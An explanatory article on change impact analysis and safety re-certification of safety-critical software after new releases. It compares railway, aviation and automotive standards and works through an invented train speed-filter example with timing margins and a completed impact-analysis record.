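# Change impact analysis and safety re-certification after software releases

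## Why a new software release puts safety evidence in doubt

Software failures in trains, aircraft and road vehicles can kill people, and in most of these industries a regulator or an independent assessor must accept evidence that the software is safe before it enters service. That evidence describes the software as it stood on a particular date. Each new release, meaning a version issued for use in an identified configuration, may make part of the evidence out of date. Change impact analysis is the documented examination of what a proposed change affects and what the developer must redo before release. Re-certification is the renewed approval that may follow, and the work it takes depends largely on what the analysis finds.

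Change impact analysis comes from general software maintenance. In *Impact Analysis* (1993), Arnold and Bohner defined it as identifying either what to modify to make a change or what consequences the change might have. By 2016, according to *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, researchers had studied it for four decades and most safety standards in industrial use prescribed it.

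### What an approval covers

An approval applies to one configuration (an exact combination of hardware, software versions and settings), for one use, in one environment. For civil aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) defines the starting point for any change as "one unique type design configuration". An aircraft's model name doesn't reliably identify that configuration, because manufacturers choose names for business reasons and can give very different aircraft the same name or nearly identical aircraft different names.

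Railway software in Europe follows a similar principle. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), or EN 50716, covers software on board trains and in signalling. CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, gave its members until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Developers must fully define the system that will host the software, including its interfaces, application conditions, hazards and timing constraints. Much of this lies outside the code, so if an operator installed the same software on a train whose brakes take longer to act, the old evidence about stopping in time would not apply.

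A change in how software is used can also put its safety evidence in doubt. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an incoming missile because of a timekeeping defect in its software. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), nobody had designed or rigorously validated the system for prolonged continuous operation. The timing error was small but grew with every hour of operation. Two weeks before the failure, US Army officials had received Israeli data showing a 20% loss of accuracy after eight consecutive hours. Any confidence gained from earlier checks over short periods did not extend to longer ones.

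### What the evidence consists of

A work product is any item produced during development that safety evidence rests on, such as a requirement, design, source file, test report or hazard log (the running list of dangerous situations and the measures that control them). A baseline is an identified, frozen set of work products from which later changes are measured. In a software baseline, CENELEC includes the source code, executable files, configuration files, installation scripts and documentation that a release needs, along with information about the compiler and operating system. Compiler information belongs in the baseline because a different compiler version can produce a different program from the same source code.

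How much evidence a developer needs depends on the integrity level, a grade of rigour based on how dangerous a failure would be. Railways use Basic Integrity followed by four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aviation has software levels from E, which has no objectives, up to A. The same small edit can therefore take an afternoon's work in one component and weeks in another.

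Traceability means keeping a record of the links between hazards, requirements, design, code and tests. An engineer who edits a function can use good links to look up which requirement the function implements and which hazard that requirement controls. If the links are poor or missing, someone has to work them out again, usually from documents that other people wrote.

Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks that the output of a development step meets the requirements set for that step. Validation checks that the finished software or system is right for its intended use. Software can pass verification and fail validation, for instance when it correctly implements a requirement that was written only for dry rails. In an independent assessment, someone separate from the team that made the product judges the product and its evidence.

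Safety certification requires this much evidence because testing and careful development cannot prove that software is free of faults. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove a complex safety-related program free of faults, especially mistakes in specification and design. A proof that code matches its specification would not expose a mistake in the specification. Confidence therefore has to come from many partial results, each obtained from a particular version under particular assumptions, and a new release can put any of them in doubt.

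### Safety cases and compliance evidence

Industries differ in how they assemble these results for approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid) divides it into requirements, evidence, the argument that connects the two, and context, which includes the assumptions behind the argument. Some definitions add that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) leaves those adjectives out, reasoning that a bad safety case is still a safety case. This broader definition is useful when software changes, because the old safety case still reads persuasively after a release and someone has to find out whether it is still valid.

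Railways and defence normally require a safety case. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before certification and approval, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also found very little work testing whether safety cases deliver the benefits their proponents expect. The term also has a broader meaning in railways. NZTA's *What is a rail safety case* explains that the safety case required by New Zealand law covers a whole organisation's approach to its risks, including its resources, competence and culture. A software release mainly affects the safety case for a particular product, though a large enough change could also affect the operator's safety case.

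In civil aviation, the applicant shows, regulation by regulation, that the design meets the airworthiness rules, and the regulator approves that body of evidence. For software, the applicant usually follows DO-178C, an industry guidance document that lists the objectives a developer must satisfy at each software level. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way of showing compliance, though not the only one.

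Safety cases and compliance evidence both serve to justify that software is safe. Holloway and Graydon, working at NASA for the FAA, went through DO-178C from level D up to level A and wrote out the safety argument that its objectives imply. They found it difficult to discern the warrants, meaning the reasons why a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion. When a software change makes a test result stale, an engineer with a good safety case can look up which claim the test supported and why the claim needed it. With compliance evidence, the engineer can find the objective the test satisfied, which is enough to know what to redo but may be less help in judging how much the loss matters.

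### A ten-line change on a train

Even a small software change can put safety evidence in doubt. In an invented example, software on board a train compares the measured speed with the permitted speed and requests braking when the train goes too fast. When the wheels slip on wet rails, single speed readings jump, and trains have been braking for no reason. A developer fixes this by replacing the latest reading with the average of the last ten, taken a tenth of a second apart. The fix is ten lines in one file, and release 3.3 replaces release 3.2.

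In the old test, a simulated train running steadily at 165 km/h, where the limit was 160, triggered a brake request. That result still holds for release 3.2, but nobody has run the test on release 3.3. Regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether a change broke something that used to work, fills this gap with little effort. The test will pass on release 3.3 because, at a steady speed, the average of ten readings equals the latest one.

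The speed calculation shares a processor with several other tasks, including the one that sends the brake request, and all of them must finish within a 100-millisecond cycle. For the timing analysis, an engineer added up the longest time each task could take and got 95 milliseconds. The new averaging loop adds 3 milliseconds, so the worst case is now 98. The tasks still fit, but the margin has shrunk from 5 milliseconds to 2, and nobody will know either fact until someone redoes the sum.

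The most serious damage is to the hazard analysis, which relies on the assumption that the software will request the brakes within 0.3 seconds of the train passing its speed limit. Engineers used that figure to calculate stopping distances. The ten readings being averaged are between 0 and 0.9 seconds old, with a mean age of 0.45 seconds. When a train is accelerating steadily, the averaged speed therefore crosses the limit about 0.45 seconds after the real speed does. At 160 km/h, the train covers 20 metres in that time. This delay makes the assumption false, and the steady-speed test could not have revealed the problem.

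Code review might catch the delay if the reviewer knew about the 0.3 seconds. But the developer had no reason to open the document containing that figure while fixing a problem with wet rails. Change impact analysis is largely meant to get someone to check such documents when the software changes.

### Changed items and affected items

In the example, the developer changed one source file and, with it, the program built from that file. The brake-request task, the timing analysis, the hazard analysis and the stopping-distance calculation did not change, but they all need another review. An item is changed if somebody has altered it, and affected if its safety evidence may no longer hold, whether or not anybody has altered it.

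The FAA's aviation guidance likewise warns that an area with no physical change may still count as affected. The test is whether the area needs a new finding of compliance. In one example, an aircraft gains an extra fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit. The original tanks are unchanged, but the addition alters how fuel moves between tanks and how the aircraft measures fuel quantity, so the entire fuel system may count as affected.

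*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, by Jaradat and Graydon, describes a fuel-level monitor for heavy road vehicles in which five threads, or separately scheduled parts of a program, share one processor. Engineers had used an automated checker to show that the design could not get stuck in an endless loop of unproductive activity. If a developer then removes one thread and moves its work into another, the monitor keeps the same functions, but the analysis describes the old design and someone has to run it again. According to the paper, evidence goes out of date because it reflects either old work products or old assumptions. The train's test report and timing analysis reflect old work products, while its hazard analysis reflects old assumptions.

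The distinction also limits how much must be re-evaluated. A US rule from 2000 required applicants to show that the "changed product" met the applicable standards, which could be read as requiring them to re-evaluate a whole aircraft after every modification. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the agency replaced the phrase in 2012 with "change and areas affected by the change" to limit the applicant's responsibility to what the rule had intended. Everything else can keep its existing approval, provided the applicant can justify calling it unaffected.

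That support is hardest to give where the evidence rests on assumptions. Kelly and McDermid call the spread of consequences through a safety case a "ripple effect", and they found that many existing safety cases left their assumptions implicit, which makes a ripple hard to follow. In their example, the safety argument for a warning buzzer in British train cabs depends on drivers heeding it. A driver who hears the buzzer too often may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the argument then fails even though the equipment has not changed. A release that makes a warning sound more often could have the same result. Regulators have not fully settled how to treat assumptions either. In July 2026 an advisory committee on the American changed-product rule, CPR ARC (2026), recommended that the FAA clearly define "assumptions used for certification".

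### What "software-defined" adds

A software-defined system is one whose functions are set largely by software and can be changed after delivery without replacing hardware. All the difficulties described so far can also occur in other systems, but the design of software-defined systems makes each of them more common.

In an older train, speed supervision and door control might run on separate processors, so new code in one could not take computing time from the other. Software-defined designs put more functions on a shared computer, where changing one function can affect others that nobody changed. Designers can contain this by separating functions within the computer, and CENELEC allows well-separated parts to have different integrity levels. The developer then has to demonstrate the separation, and a later release can put that demonstration in doubt as well.

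Updates also arrive remotely, so vehicles no longer have to go to a workshop, where a technician would have seen which parts each one carried. Some vehicles may install an update while others miss it, leaving a fleet in several configurations at once, and evidence gathered on one configuration does not automatically cover the others.

More frequent releases also increase the amount of analysis needed. A developer who moves from one release every two years to one a month has 24 releases to analyse in the time there used to be one. Research has begun to treat this analysis as continuous. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes re-examining the safety argument after software updates, reconfigurations, new features and persistent alerts from the running system, using automation for low-impact claims and people for high-stakes ones.

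Delaying an update also carries a security risk, because attackers can exploit a known weakness until the operator installs the correction. *Software is infrastructure* argues that in safety-critical settings, making updates feasible, timely and secure matters as much as writing correct software. CENELEC acknowledges that the need for fast updates against security threats conflicts with the thorough development, testing, validation and approval that safety-related software needs before any update is released.

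## What safety standards require after a change

Safety standards in railways, aviation, road vehicles and process plants require much the same of a developer who wants to change approved software. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues found in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that most standards have the same requirements for impact analysis, but that several, including IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, give no guidance on how to carry out or document it. The lack of guidance lets developers and assessors agree on what each case needs, but it leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark".

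The common rule has six steps. The wet-rail fix from the train example shows what each involves.

1. Someone writes a change request. Here it asks the developer to smooth the speed readings so that trains stop braking for no reason.
2. An engineer analyses what the change could affect and what the team will have to check again. The assumption that the software requests the brakes within 0.3 seconds should come to light at this point.
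3. A person or body with the authority to do so approves the change before anyone implements it.
4. The developer goes back to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle, the series of phases that runs from requirements through design, coding and testing to validation and maintenance.
5. The developer works forward again through all the later phases, redoing as much of each as the change calls for.
6. The developer updates the safety documents, including any safety case, so that they describe the new release.

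Approval comes third because refusing a change at that stage wastes little work. Once the new code exists and works in the laboratory, everyone involved has a reason to want the analysis to find the change acceptable.

### Returning to a lifecycle phase

Railway software has one of the strictest versions of this rule. For every change, CENELEC's EN 50716 requires the developer to return to an appropriate lifecycle phase and carry out all the later phases under their normal rules.

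The phase the developer returns to largely determines how much work follows. If a programmer typed a wrong number and the design document has the right one, the developer can return to coding and redo the testing that follows. The averaging fix needs more work, though it looks just as small, because the software requirements didn't specify how much delay the braking function could tolerate. The developer has to return to the requirements, add the 0.3-second limit and design a filter that meets it. If the developer returned only to coding, the new release could pass every later test even if the delay was too long, because testers write their tests from the requirements, which didn't include a limit.

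Depending on the change, a developer working forward may revalidate only the changed components, all affected components or the complete system, and the software validation plan has to cover that choice. EN 50716 doesn't prescribe a lifecycle model, so a team that works in short iterations can follow the same rule.

CENELEC requires maintenance to have at least the same level of expertise, tools, documentation, planning and management as the original development, with the same independence between the people involved. Railway software can stay in service for decades, long enough that the original team may have left and the original compiler may no longer run on the developer's current computers. The developer must therefore keep the whole development environment under configuration control, including the tools, test files and supporting hardware.

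EN 50716 applies in full to an existing system only when the system undergoes a major modification. For minor changes, only the maintenance clause applies, which covers all changes, "even those of a minor nature". The supplier must decide whether a change is major or minor, and justify the decision, before starting work.

### How the standards compare

| Standard | What triggers the duty | What the developer must re-establish | Who authorises |
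|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716, railway software | Every change, reported problem or enhancement | Verification, validation and, from SIL 1 upwards, independent assessment | The authority named in the maintenance plan |
| EN 50129, railway signalling systems | Every change request, with a return to the lifecycle if the change could affect safety | An acceptable level of safety and an up-to-date safety case | The safety authority, by its own procedure |
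| IEC 61508, general industry | A modification request, with a return to the lifecycle if the change affects functional safety | The results of every repeated phase | Whoever the developer's procedures designate |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Every change request | All affected work products | Authorised people in the project |
| DO-178C section 12.1, airborne software | Modified software, a new aircraft installation or a new development environment | The intended function and compliance with the agreed objectives | The aviation regulator |

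EN 50716 requires analysis in the widest range of cases because it calls for a safety impact analysis of each reported problem. The duty begins when a driver reports needless braking, for example, before anyone has decided to change the code. While engineers investigate, they must also take interim measures in proportion to the risk, such as a lower speed limit in rain. The maintenance rules also cover application data, the settings that adapt general-purpose software to a particular installation, so correcting a gradient in a track database counts as a change even if no programmer was involved. A new compiler version needs its own justification, although evidence for the old version can count if the new one works with the other tools and is unlikely to contain significant new faults.

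The signalling standard, EN 50129, requires the developer to check every change request against the safety documentation, even if the request has nothing to do with safety. The developer repeats part of the lifecycle only if the change could affect the safety of the system, associated systems or the environment. A request to reword a maintenance menu might need only the initial check under EN 50129. But signalling software also has to meet EN 50716, so the new wording would still go back through a software phase.

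IEC 61508 resembles EN 50129 in this respect. Its definition of impact analysis, which Myklebust and colleagues quote, covers a change's effects on other functions and components in the same system, and on other systems.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, gives "change" and "modification" different meanings. A change alters an item (a vehicle system or combination of systems) during its life, while a modification creates a new item from an existing one. Correcting the braking software of a car already in production is a change, and adapting that software for a new model is a modification. *ISO 26262-8:2018*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists change management among the supporting processes in part 8 of the standard. The rules for modification are elsewhere and cover how much of the lifecycle a project can leave out when it reuses earlier work.

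The FAA also tells applicants to review the service record of approved aviation software before modifying or reusing it. The review covers safety-related difficulties, mandatory corrections and open problem reports. Applicants must plan how to resolve any deficiencies that could affect the new installation, and must correct related weaknesses in their development process before modifying the software. Without this review, a developer could make a careful change to a program that already had a known fault.

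The standards also differ in their criteria for accepting a change. Under EN 50129, the developer has to show that the modification "does not unacceptably reduce the level of safety", so a small reduction is possible if the result remains acceptable. The FAA asks whether the modified software performs its intended function and still satisfies the agreed means of compliance, which for most applicants means the objectives of DO-178C. The developer of the train's new speed filter would have to argue that stopping distances remain acceptable. The developer of a similar filter for an aircraft would work from the affected objectives, and a separate system-level process would address the effect on the aircraft. SAE International's ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, covers that process and has its own provisions on modifications.

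CENELEC allows the developer to update the safety case or supplement it with separate documents. Supplements are quicker to write, but after ten releases, a reader might have to combine the original case with ten supplements to work out the current argument.

### Who authorises a change

Approval to start work on a change and approval to put the changed software into service are separate decisions. CENELEC requires both for railway software. The maintenance plan must cover authorisation of the modification and define the authority that approves the changed software. An independent assessor examines modifications from SIL 1 upwards.

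A safety authority outside the developer's organisation makes the final decision on the signalling system as a whole. The draft of the latest EN 50129, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *EN 50129:2026* (2026), defines this authority as the body that authorises the system's operation. The standard is written partly for safety authorities but doesn't set out an approval process for them, so two countries can both apply it and require different paperwork.

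IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 leave more to the developer. Under ISO 26262, authorised people in the project use the impact analysis to accept, reject or postpone a change request. The law and the customer determine whether anyone outside the company must also agree. Companies that seek certification under IEC 61508 bring in an outside body, which uses the impact analysis report as one of its main inputs. According to Myklebust and colleagues, inadequate reports have left some products unapproved and delayed others by months or even years. They base this on their experience of certification projects and give no figures for how often it happens.

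In aviation, the applicant carries out the impact analysis and the resulting verification, then summarises the results for the regulator. The FAA accepts this summary in either the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out the work in advance, or the Software Accomplishment Summary, which reports on it at the end. An applicant who uses only the accomplishment summary risks the regulator disagreeing with the analysis after the work is complete.

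### Small changes that add up

A change can pass its own impact analysis and still contribute to an unsafe release. Suppose the train's developer finds a speed filter that reacts quickly enough and adds 3 milliseconds to the processor's work. Two colleagues are preparing a better check on the door sensors that adds 1.5 milliseconds and a diagnostic log that adds 1 millisecond, both for the same release. Release 3.2 had a margin of 5 milliseconds in its 100-millisecond cycle, so each change fits on its own, but together they add 5.5 milliseconds and exceed the margin.

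Each engineer compares one change with that margin and correctly concludes that it fits. Together the changes add 5.5 milliseconds, which raises the worst case to 100.5 milliseconds, so the last task in the cycle can finish late. If that task sends the brake request, the request may miss its deadline. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, because it appears only when every task takes close to its longest time in the same cycle.

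If the margin is M and the changes use d₁, d₂ and so on, the release is safe in this respect only when d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ M. Checking that each d is smaller than M isn't enough. The same rule applies to memory, network capacity and any other resource that several functions share.

Changes can also conflict without using up a shared resource. Suppose two parts of a program both reject impossible speed readings. One developer removes the first check to save time because the second remains, while another removes the second because the first remains. Each developer's reasoning is correct for the old release, but the new release has no check. An impact analysis describes a change to a particular baseline, so its conclusion may not hold if something else in that baseline also changes.

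CENELEC requires the impact analysis to consider the cumulative impact when a developer applies several changes, and a note warns that several changes together might require a complete retest. The clause doesn't specify how far back to count. A developer who considers only the changes in the current release would catch the timing problem above, but might miss a margin that shrinks by half a millisecond in each of eleven releases. Counting from the last completely validated baseline is safer, as is keeping a running total for each shared resource and updating it with every new change.

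The rule is least explicit for older systems. It appears in EN 50716's general clause on change control, but minor changes to existing systems fall only under the maintenance clause, which cites the general clause as a "see also". On a strict reading, a supplier making many minor changes to an old system so has no express duty to add them up, although a cumulative check seems most useful for such systems. Each change still needs an analysis of its effect on the overall system, and a careful assessor would probably ask about the total.

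The diagnostic log can have only Basic Integrity while sharing a processor with the SIL 4 braking function, as long as evidence shows that the log can't take too much processor time. If a series of small changes undermines that evidence, CENELEC requires the developer to manage all the components at the highest integrity level, so the log then needs SIL 4 treatment.

### Editions in force in December 2026

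Several of these standards are changing, and a developer who modifies old software has to find out which edition applies. CENELEC's EN 50716 replaced two standards, EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on board trains. Its Slovak edition cancels both from 30 October 2026.

A new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), appeared in May 2026, and members have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The foreword lists significant changes on cybersecurity, tools and safety qualification tests but none to the clause on modification, so the duties described above are probably much the same. The new edition applies to modifications of systems already in service "so far as reasonably practicable". As a result, the modified part of a system may comply with the new edition and the rest with the old one, in which case the developer can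 no longer declare the whole system compliant with either.

Under EU law, products made to a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, the 2018 edition of EN 50129 keeps that status until the Journal publishes an amendment. The newest edition can therefore lack this legal backing for a time.

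The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. The 61508 Association, whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Voting on the third edition of the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an online catalogue entry that lists new requirements on regression testing. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the third edition of part 1, which introduces requirements on levels of independence, closed the same day.

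The revision of ISO 26262 is further behind. The 2018 edition of part 8 still applies, and ISS's *ISO/DIS 26262-8* shows the next edition as a draft at the ballot stage, dated 14 October 2026.

In aviation, DO-178C dates from December 2011 and ARP4754B from December 2023. Some of DO-178C's companion documents are being revised. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the web page of a European working group that collaborates with its American counterpart, gives June 2029 as the target for a new version of the guidance on software tools.

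Many aircraft carry software written under earlier versions of DO-178. The FAA lets a developer modify such software under the version used for its original approval if the plans, processes and development environment are still usable and the developer doesn't claim compliance with DO-178C. The software's original level must also be high enough for the new installation. Software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A, the 1985 version, is acceptable if the new installation needs level B, C or D. If the installation needs level A, the developer must first bring the software baseline and its processes up to DO-178C, however small the change.

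## What the impact analysis must record

An engineer must record an impact analysis for people who took no part in it. Testers use the record to plan their work, and an independent assessor uses it to decide what to examine. Years later, someone may consult it to find out why nobody retested a part of the system, such as the doors. Standards list what the record must contain but generally leave the layout to the developer.

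### Railway software

CENELEC divides the record for railway software between two documents. The first, the Software Change Record, covers a single maintenance activity and has four parts:

1. The change request, with the software version, the nature of the fault, the required change and where the request came from.
2. An analysis of the impact on the overall system, including hardware, software, human interaction, the environment and possible interactions.
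3. A detailed specification of the change.
4. Revalidation, regression testing and re-assessment, to the extent that the integrity level requires.

The impact analysis in part 2 covers much more than the code. For the wet-rail fix, an engineer would have to consider the brakes, the rails, and the drivers who have got used to needless braking.

The other document, the Software Maintenance Record, covers one software item for its whole life. The supplier opens it before the first release and keeps it up to date. It contains references to every change record, the evaluation of each change's impact, test cases with their regression data, and the configuration history. It is also a good place to keep running totals for shared resources such as processor time, although the standard doesn't require them.

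The impact analysis must also record what re-verification, re-validation and re-assessment the change needs. For a new speed filter, re-verification would include checking the design against the 0.3-second limit. Re-validation would include running the finished software on simulated wet-rail journeys, and the independent assessor would examine the results during re-assessment. Because authorisation comes before implementation, whoever approves the change can see how much work it will involve. The verifier later checks the change record for internal consistency, so a record that lists a required test but not its result should fail this check.

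### Airborne software

The shortest current list for aircraft is in the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (AC 00-69, 2017). It starts with the released baseline on which the developer will build, followed by a summary of the changes and their impact, the problem reports that the release will resolve, and any functions that it will add or activate. The list includes activated functions because approved software can contain functions that stay dormant until a later release switches them on.

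The analysis then covers changes in eight areas, where they apply:

- the software level, since a function that moves from level C to level B needs more evidence even if its code stays the same
- the development or verification environment, such as a new test bench
- the software processes, such as a different review procedure
- tools, including a new version of a tool or a new use for an old one
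- the processor, other hardware and their interfaces
- configuration data, especially data that switch functions on or off
- the software's interfaces and its input and output requirements
- requirements, design, architecture and code, including items that the change affects without modifying them

A developer could make a change in any of the first six areas without editing source code. For each area that applies, the analysis describes the impact and identifies the work needed to satisfy DO-178C and keep the aircraft safe. The FAA says the list is best practice and not guidance, so an applicant can organise the analysis differently. The duty to carry out the analysis comes from DO-178C and the FAA circular that recognises it.

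### The longer list that the FAA withdrew

Until 2018 the FAA had a more detailed list, in Chapter 11 of its *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003). It contained ten analyses for FAA staff and the engineers who act on the agency's behalf to look for, as applicable.

| Analysis | What the applicant had to find out |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design, code and tests the change could affect |
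| Memory margin | Whether enough spare memory remains |
| Timing margin | Whether tasks still meet their deadlines with an acceptable margin |
| Data flow | Whether changes in the data that components exchange do any harm |
| Control flow | Whether changes in how components call one another do any harm |
| Input and output | Whether data buses, memory access and devices still meet their requirements |
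| Development environment and process | Whether a new compiler option or tool could harm the software |
| Operational characteristics | Whether changes to filters, limits or fault handling have adverse effects |
| Certification maintenance requirements | Whether the aircraft needs new or different mandatory maintenance checks |
| Partitioning | Whether the barriers that protect functions from one another still work |

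The chapter also gave numerical examples of changes that could harm safety, including those that leave less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare, or that require redoing more than half of the coverage analysis. Release 3.2 already had a timing margin of only 5%, below the 10% threshold, so the train's timing deserves attention whatever filter the developer chooses.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49A, March 2018) deleted chapters 5 to 16. The FAA cited duplication and conflict, since two newer circulars, including AC 00-69, covered some of the topics. It dropped the other topics. Applicants still had to analyse their changes, but they lost most of the detailed guidance. AC 00-69's list for impact analysis omits memory margins, timing margins and partitioning, and it sets no thresholds. The text also changed from instructions for reviewers of an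 analysis to optional advice for its writers.

The practical loss is probably modest for an experienced company, because DO-178C's verification objectives still cover timing and memory, but a newcomer loses more. Someone who consulted the 2003 list when changing the train's speed filter would have found filters mentioned by name and a prompt to check how the change affected the system's operation.

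### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles*, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 part 8, divides change management into change requests, their analysis, their evaluation, and the implementation and documentation of the change. The analysis must identify the affected work products, the parties involved, the potential effect on functional safety, and the schedule for making and verifying the change.

Recording the parties and the schedule matters more for cars than for most products because one vehicle contains software from many companies. If a supplier changes how a wheel-speed sensor filters its readings, the maker of the brake controller may need to repeat tests, and both companies have to deliver matching versions in time for the same release.

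Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, publishes an *Impact Analysis Template* with similar fields for the type of change, the affected work products, the verification methods, the effort and risk, the people involved, the milestones, and the potential impact on safety and security. It also has a field for dependencies on other change requests, which could reveal changes that are safe separately but unsafe together. The project's *Process Requirements* add that every change request must have a safety integrity level.

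According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description*, the project uses the form only when a change affects safety or security. Whoever writes the change request therefore has to judge its effect on safety before anyone opens the form. The request's description has to include this first analysis, and a mistake in it could mean that nobody does the fuller one.

### Labels for every element of an aircraft system

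Under ARP4754B, engineers document whether each element of an aircraft system is new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, according to *ARP4754B Explained* by Jama Software, which sells requirements software. This label determines which assurance activities the element needs.

In the train example, an additional test would be labelled new, the speed calculation modified and the brake-request task affected. Since every element needs a label, someone will notice if the engineer leaves one out.

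The FAA's 2003 order required different work for components labeled modified and those labeled affected. When a developer made more than a minor change to software approved under older rules, modified components had to meet the newer standard in full, including its measures of how much of the code the tests exercise. Affected components with unchanged code could skip those internal measures, but the developer still had to test their interfaces and the functions they served.

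ARP4754B's labels aren't compulsory. Qian, Guo and Ren (2024) point out in *ARP4754B 与 ARP4754A 的对比分析与实施建议*, their comparison of the last two editions, that the guideline is best practice and an applicant can show compliance by an equivalent method. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued in June to help companies apply the guideline, also contains only recommendations.

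Security specialists have been moving towards the same distinction. The American aerospace trade association AIA (2022) found that the guidance on analysing the security impact of changes didn't match the established processes for systems, software and hardware. It preferred an analysis covering both the direct changes and the areas they may affect.

### A report template and a form in use

Myklebust and colleagues, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the university NTNU, wanted to give manufacturers a report that assessors would accept. They proposed a template with thirteen chapters for the railway and process industries. Six are housekeeping, such as the distribution list and revision history. The other seven contain the analysis:

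- **Participants**, with their competence and experience. A team of programmers might not know, for example, that software can change how much electrical interference a device produces.
- **Deviations from normal operation** that result from the change. The team checks how the product now behaves when it fails, and whether the conditions attached to its safe use still hold.
- **Re-entry point**, the lifecycle phase to which the developer returns.
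- **Verification and validation**, which can usually start from the previous plan.
- **Assessment and authorisation**, including any new assessor, any additional country and any interpretation of a standard that the developer should discuss early.
- **Document changes**, naming every document that needs an update.
- **Conclusion**, which has to answer the question "Why should the assessor believe your result?"

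The researchers also advise teams to consider the risk of doing nothing. Leaving release 3.2 in service, for instance, would mean more sudden braking with passengers standing in the aisles. They drew the template from standards, published research and their own certification projects, but do not report testing whether it speeds up product approval.

Forms used in industry can be shorter. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) reproduces a twelve-question form from a company whose industrial control system has over a million lines of code and is certified to SIL 2. Developers complete the form before they commit a change, and the completed forms become part of the safety case. The questions cover the versions that contain the problem, the modified files and their integrity levels, the documents to update and the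 tests to run. Other questions go beyond impact and cover the problem's root cause and how the company could have avoided it.

The researchers interviewed 14 people at the company, in Sweden and India, and concluded that an engineer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis. The interviewees' estimates for an average analysis ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because some included the time they spent understanding the fault.

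### Where the requirements overlap

The table compares the main contents of the railway, aviation and automotive records with those of the SINTEF template. It leaves out ARP4754B, which applies to whole aircraft systems.

| What to record | EN 50716 | AC 00-69 | ISO 26262-8 | SINTEF template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Software version | Released baseline | In the change request | No separate chapter |
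| Reason for the change | Request, fault and source | Problem reports and new functions | In the change request | In the change request |
| Affected items | Overall system, including people and environment | Eight areas, including unmodified items | Affected work products | Affected documents |
| Effect on safety | Impact on the overall system | Continued safe operation | Effect on functional safety | Failure behaviour and conditions of use |
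| Checks to repeat | Re-verification, re-validation and re-assessment | Activities for each area | Verification of the change | Verification and validation steps |
| People | Authorisation, under separate rules | Not listed | Parties involved | Participants and signatories |
| Schedule | Not listed | Not listed | Required | Not listed |
| Reasons for "not affected" | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

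A company that works in several industries could use one form for all of them by taking the fullest entry in each row. It would have to add the last row itself.

### A completed record for the train

The following invented record shows the result for release 3.3. Its title names both versions, as in an impact report template from DRDO, India's defence research organisation.

The developer has replaced the average of ten readings with the middle value of the last three, so a single false reading can't trigger the brakes. The drawback is a short delay, because two readings above the limit must now arrive before the software reacts.

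The software takes a reading at the start of every 100-millisecond cycle. In the worst case, the train passes its limit just after a reading. The next two readings come 100 and 200 milliseconds later, and the processor then takes up to 98 milliseconds to send the request. The total is 200 + 98 = 298 milliseconds, just under the 300 milliseconds that the hazard analysis assumes. For release 3.2, the total is 100 + 95 = 195 milliseconds.

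**Impact analysis for the change from release 3.2 to release 3.3**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and reason | Request 118: false speed readings on wet rails make trains brake needlessly |
| Starting baseline | Release 3.2, compiler 9.4, track database 12.0 |
| Change | Use the middle value of the last three speed readings instead of the latest reading |
| Integrity level | SIL 4 |
| Lifecycle phase to return to | Software requirements, to add the 0.3-second limit |
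| Effect on safety | Worst-case time to request braking rises from 0.195 to 0.298 seconds |
| Combined effect | No other change in this release; timing margin falls from 5 to 2 milliseconds |
| Participants | Developer, tester, safety engineer, braking engineer |
| Schedule | Tests finish 16 April; release review 30 April |

**Work products**

| Work product | Version in 3.2 | Version in 3.3 | Label | Reason |
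|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | 4.1 | 4.2 | Modified | Gains the 0.3-second limit |
| Software design | 2.6 | 2.7 | Modified | Describes the new filter |
| Speed calculation, source file | 3.2 | 3.3 | Modified | Contains the new filter |
| Acceleration test | None | 1.0 | New | No earlier test measured the delay while a train speeds up |
| Brake-request task | 3.2 | 3.2 | Affected | Same code, but its speed input lags by one more reading |
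| Timing analysis | 1.8 | 1.9 | Affected | Worst case rises from 95 to 98 milliseconds |
| Hazard analysis | 5.0 | 5.1 | Affected | Assumes a brake request within 0.3 seconds |
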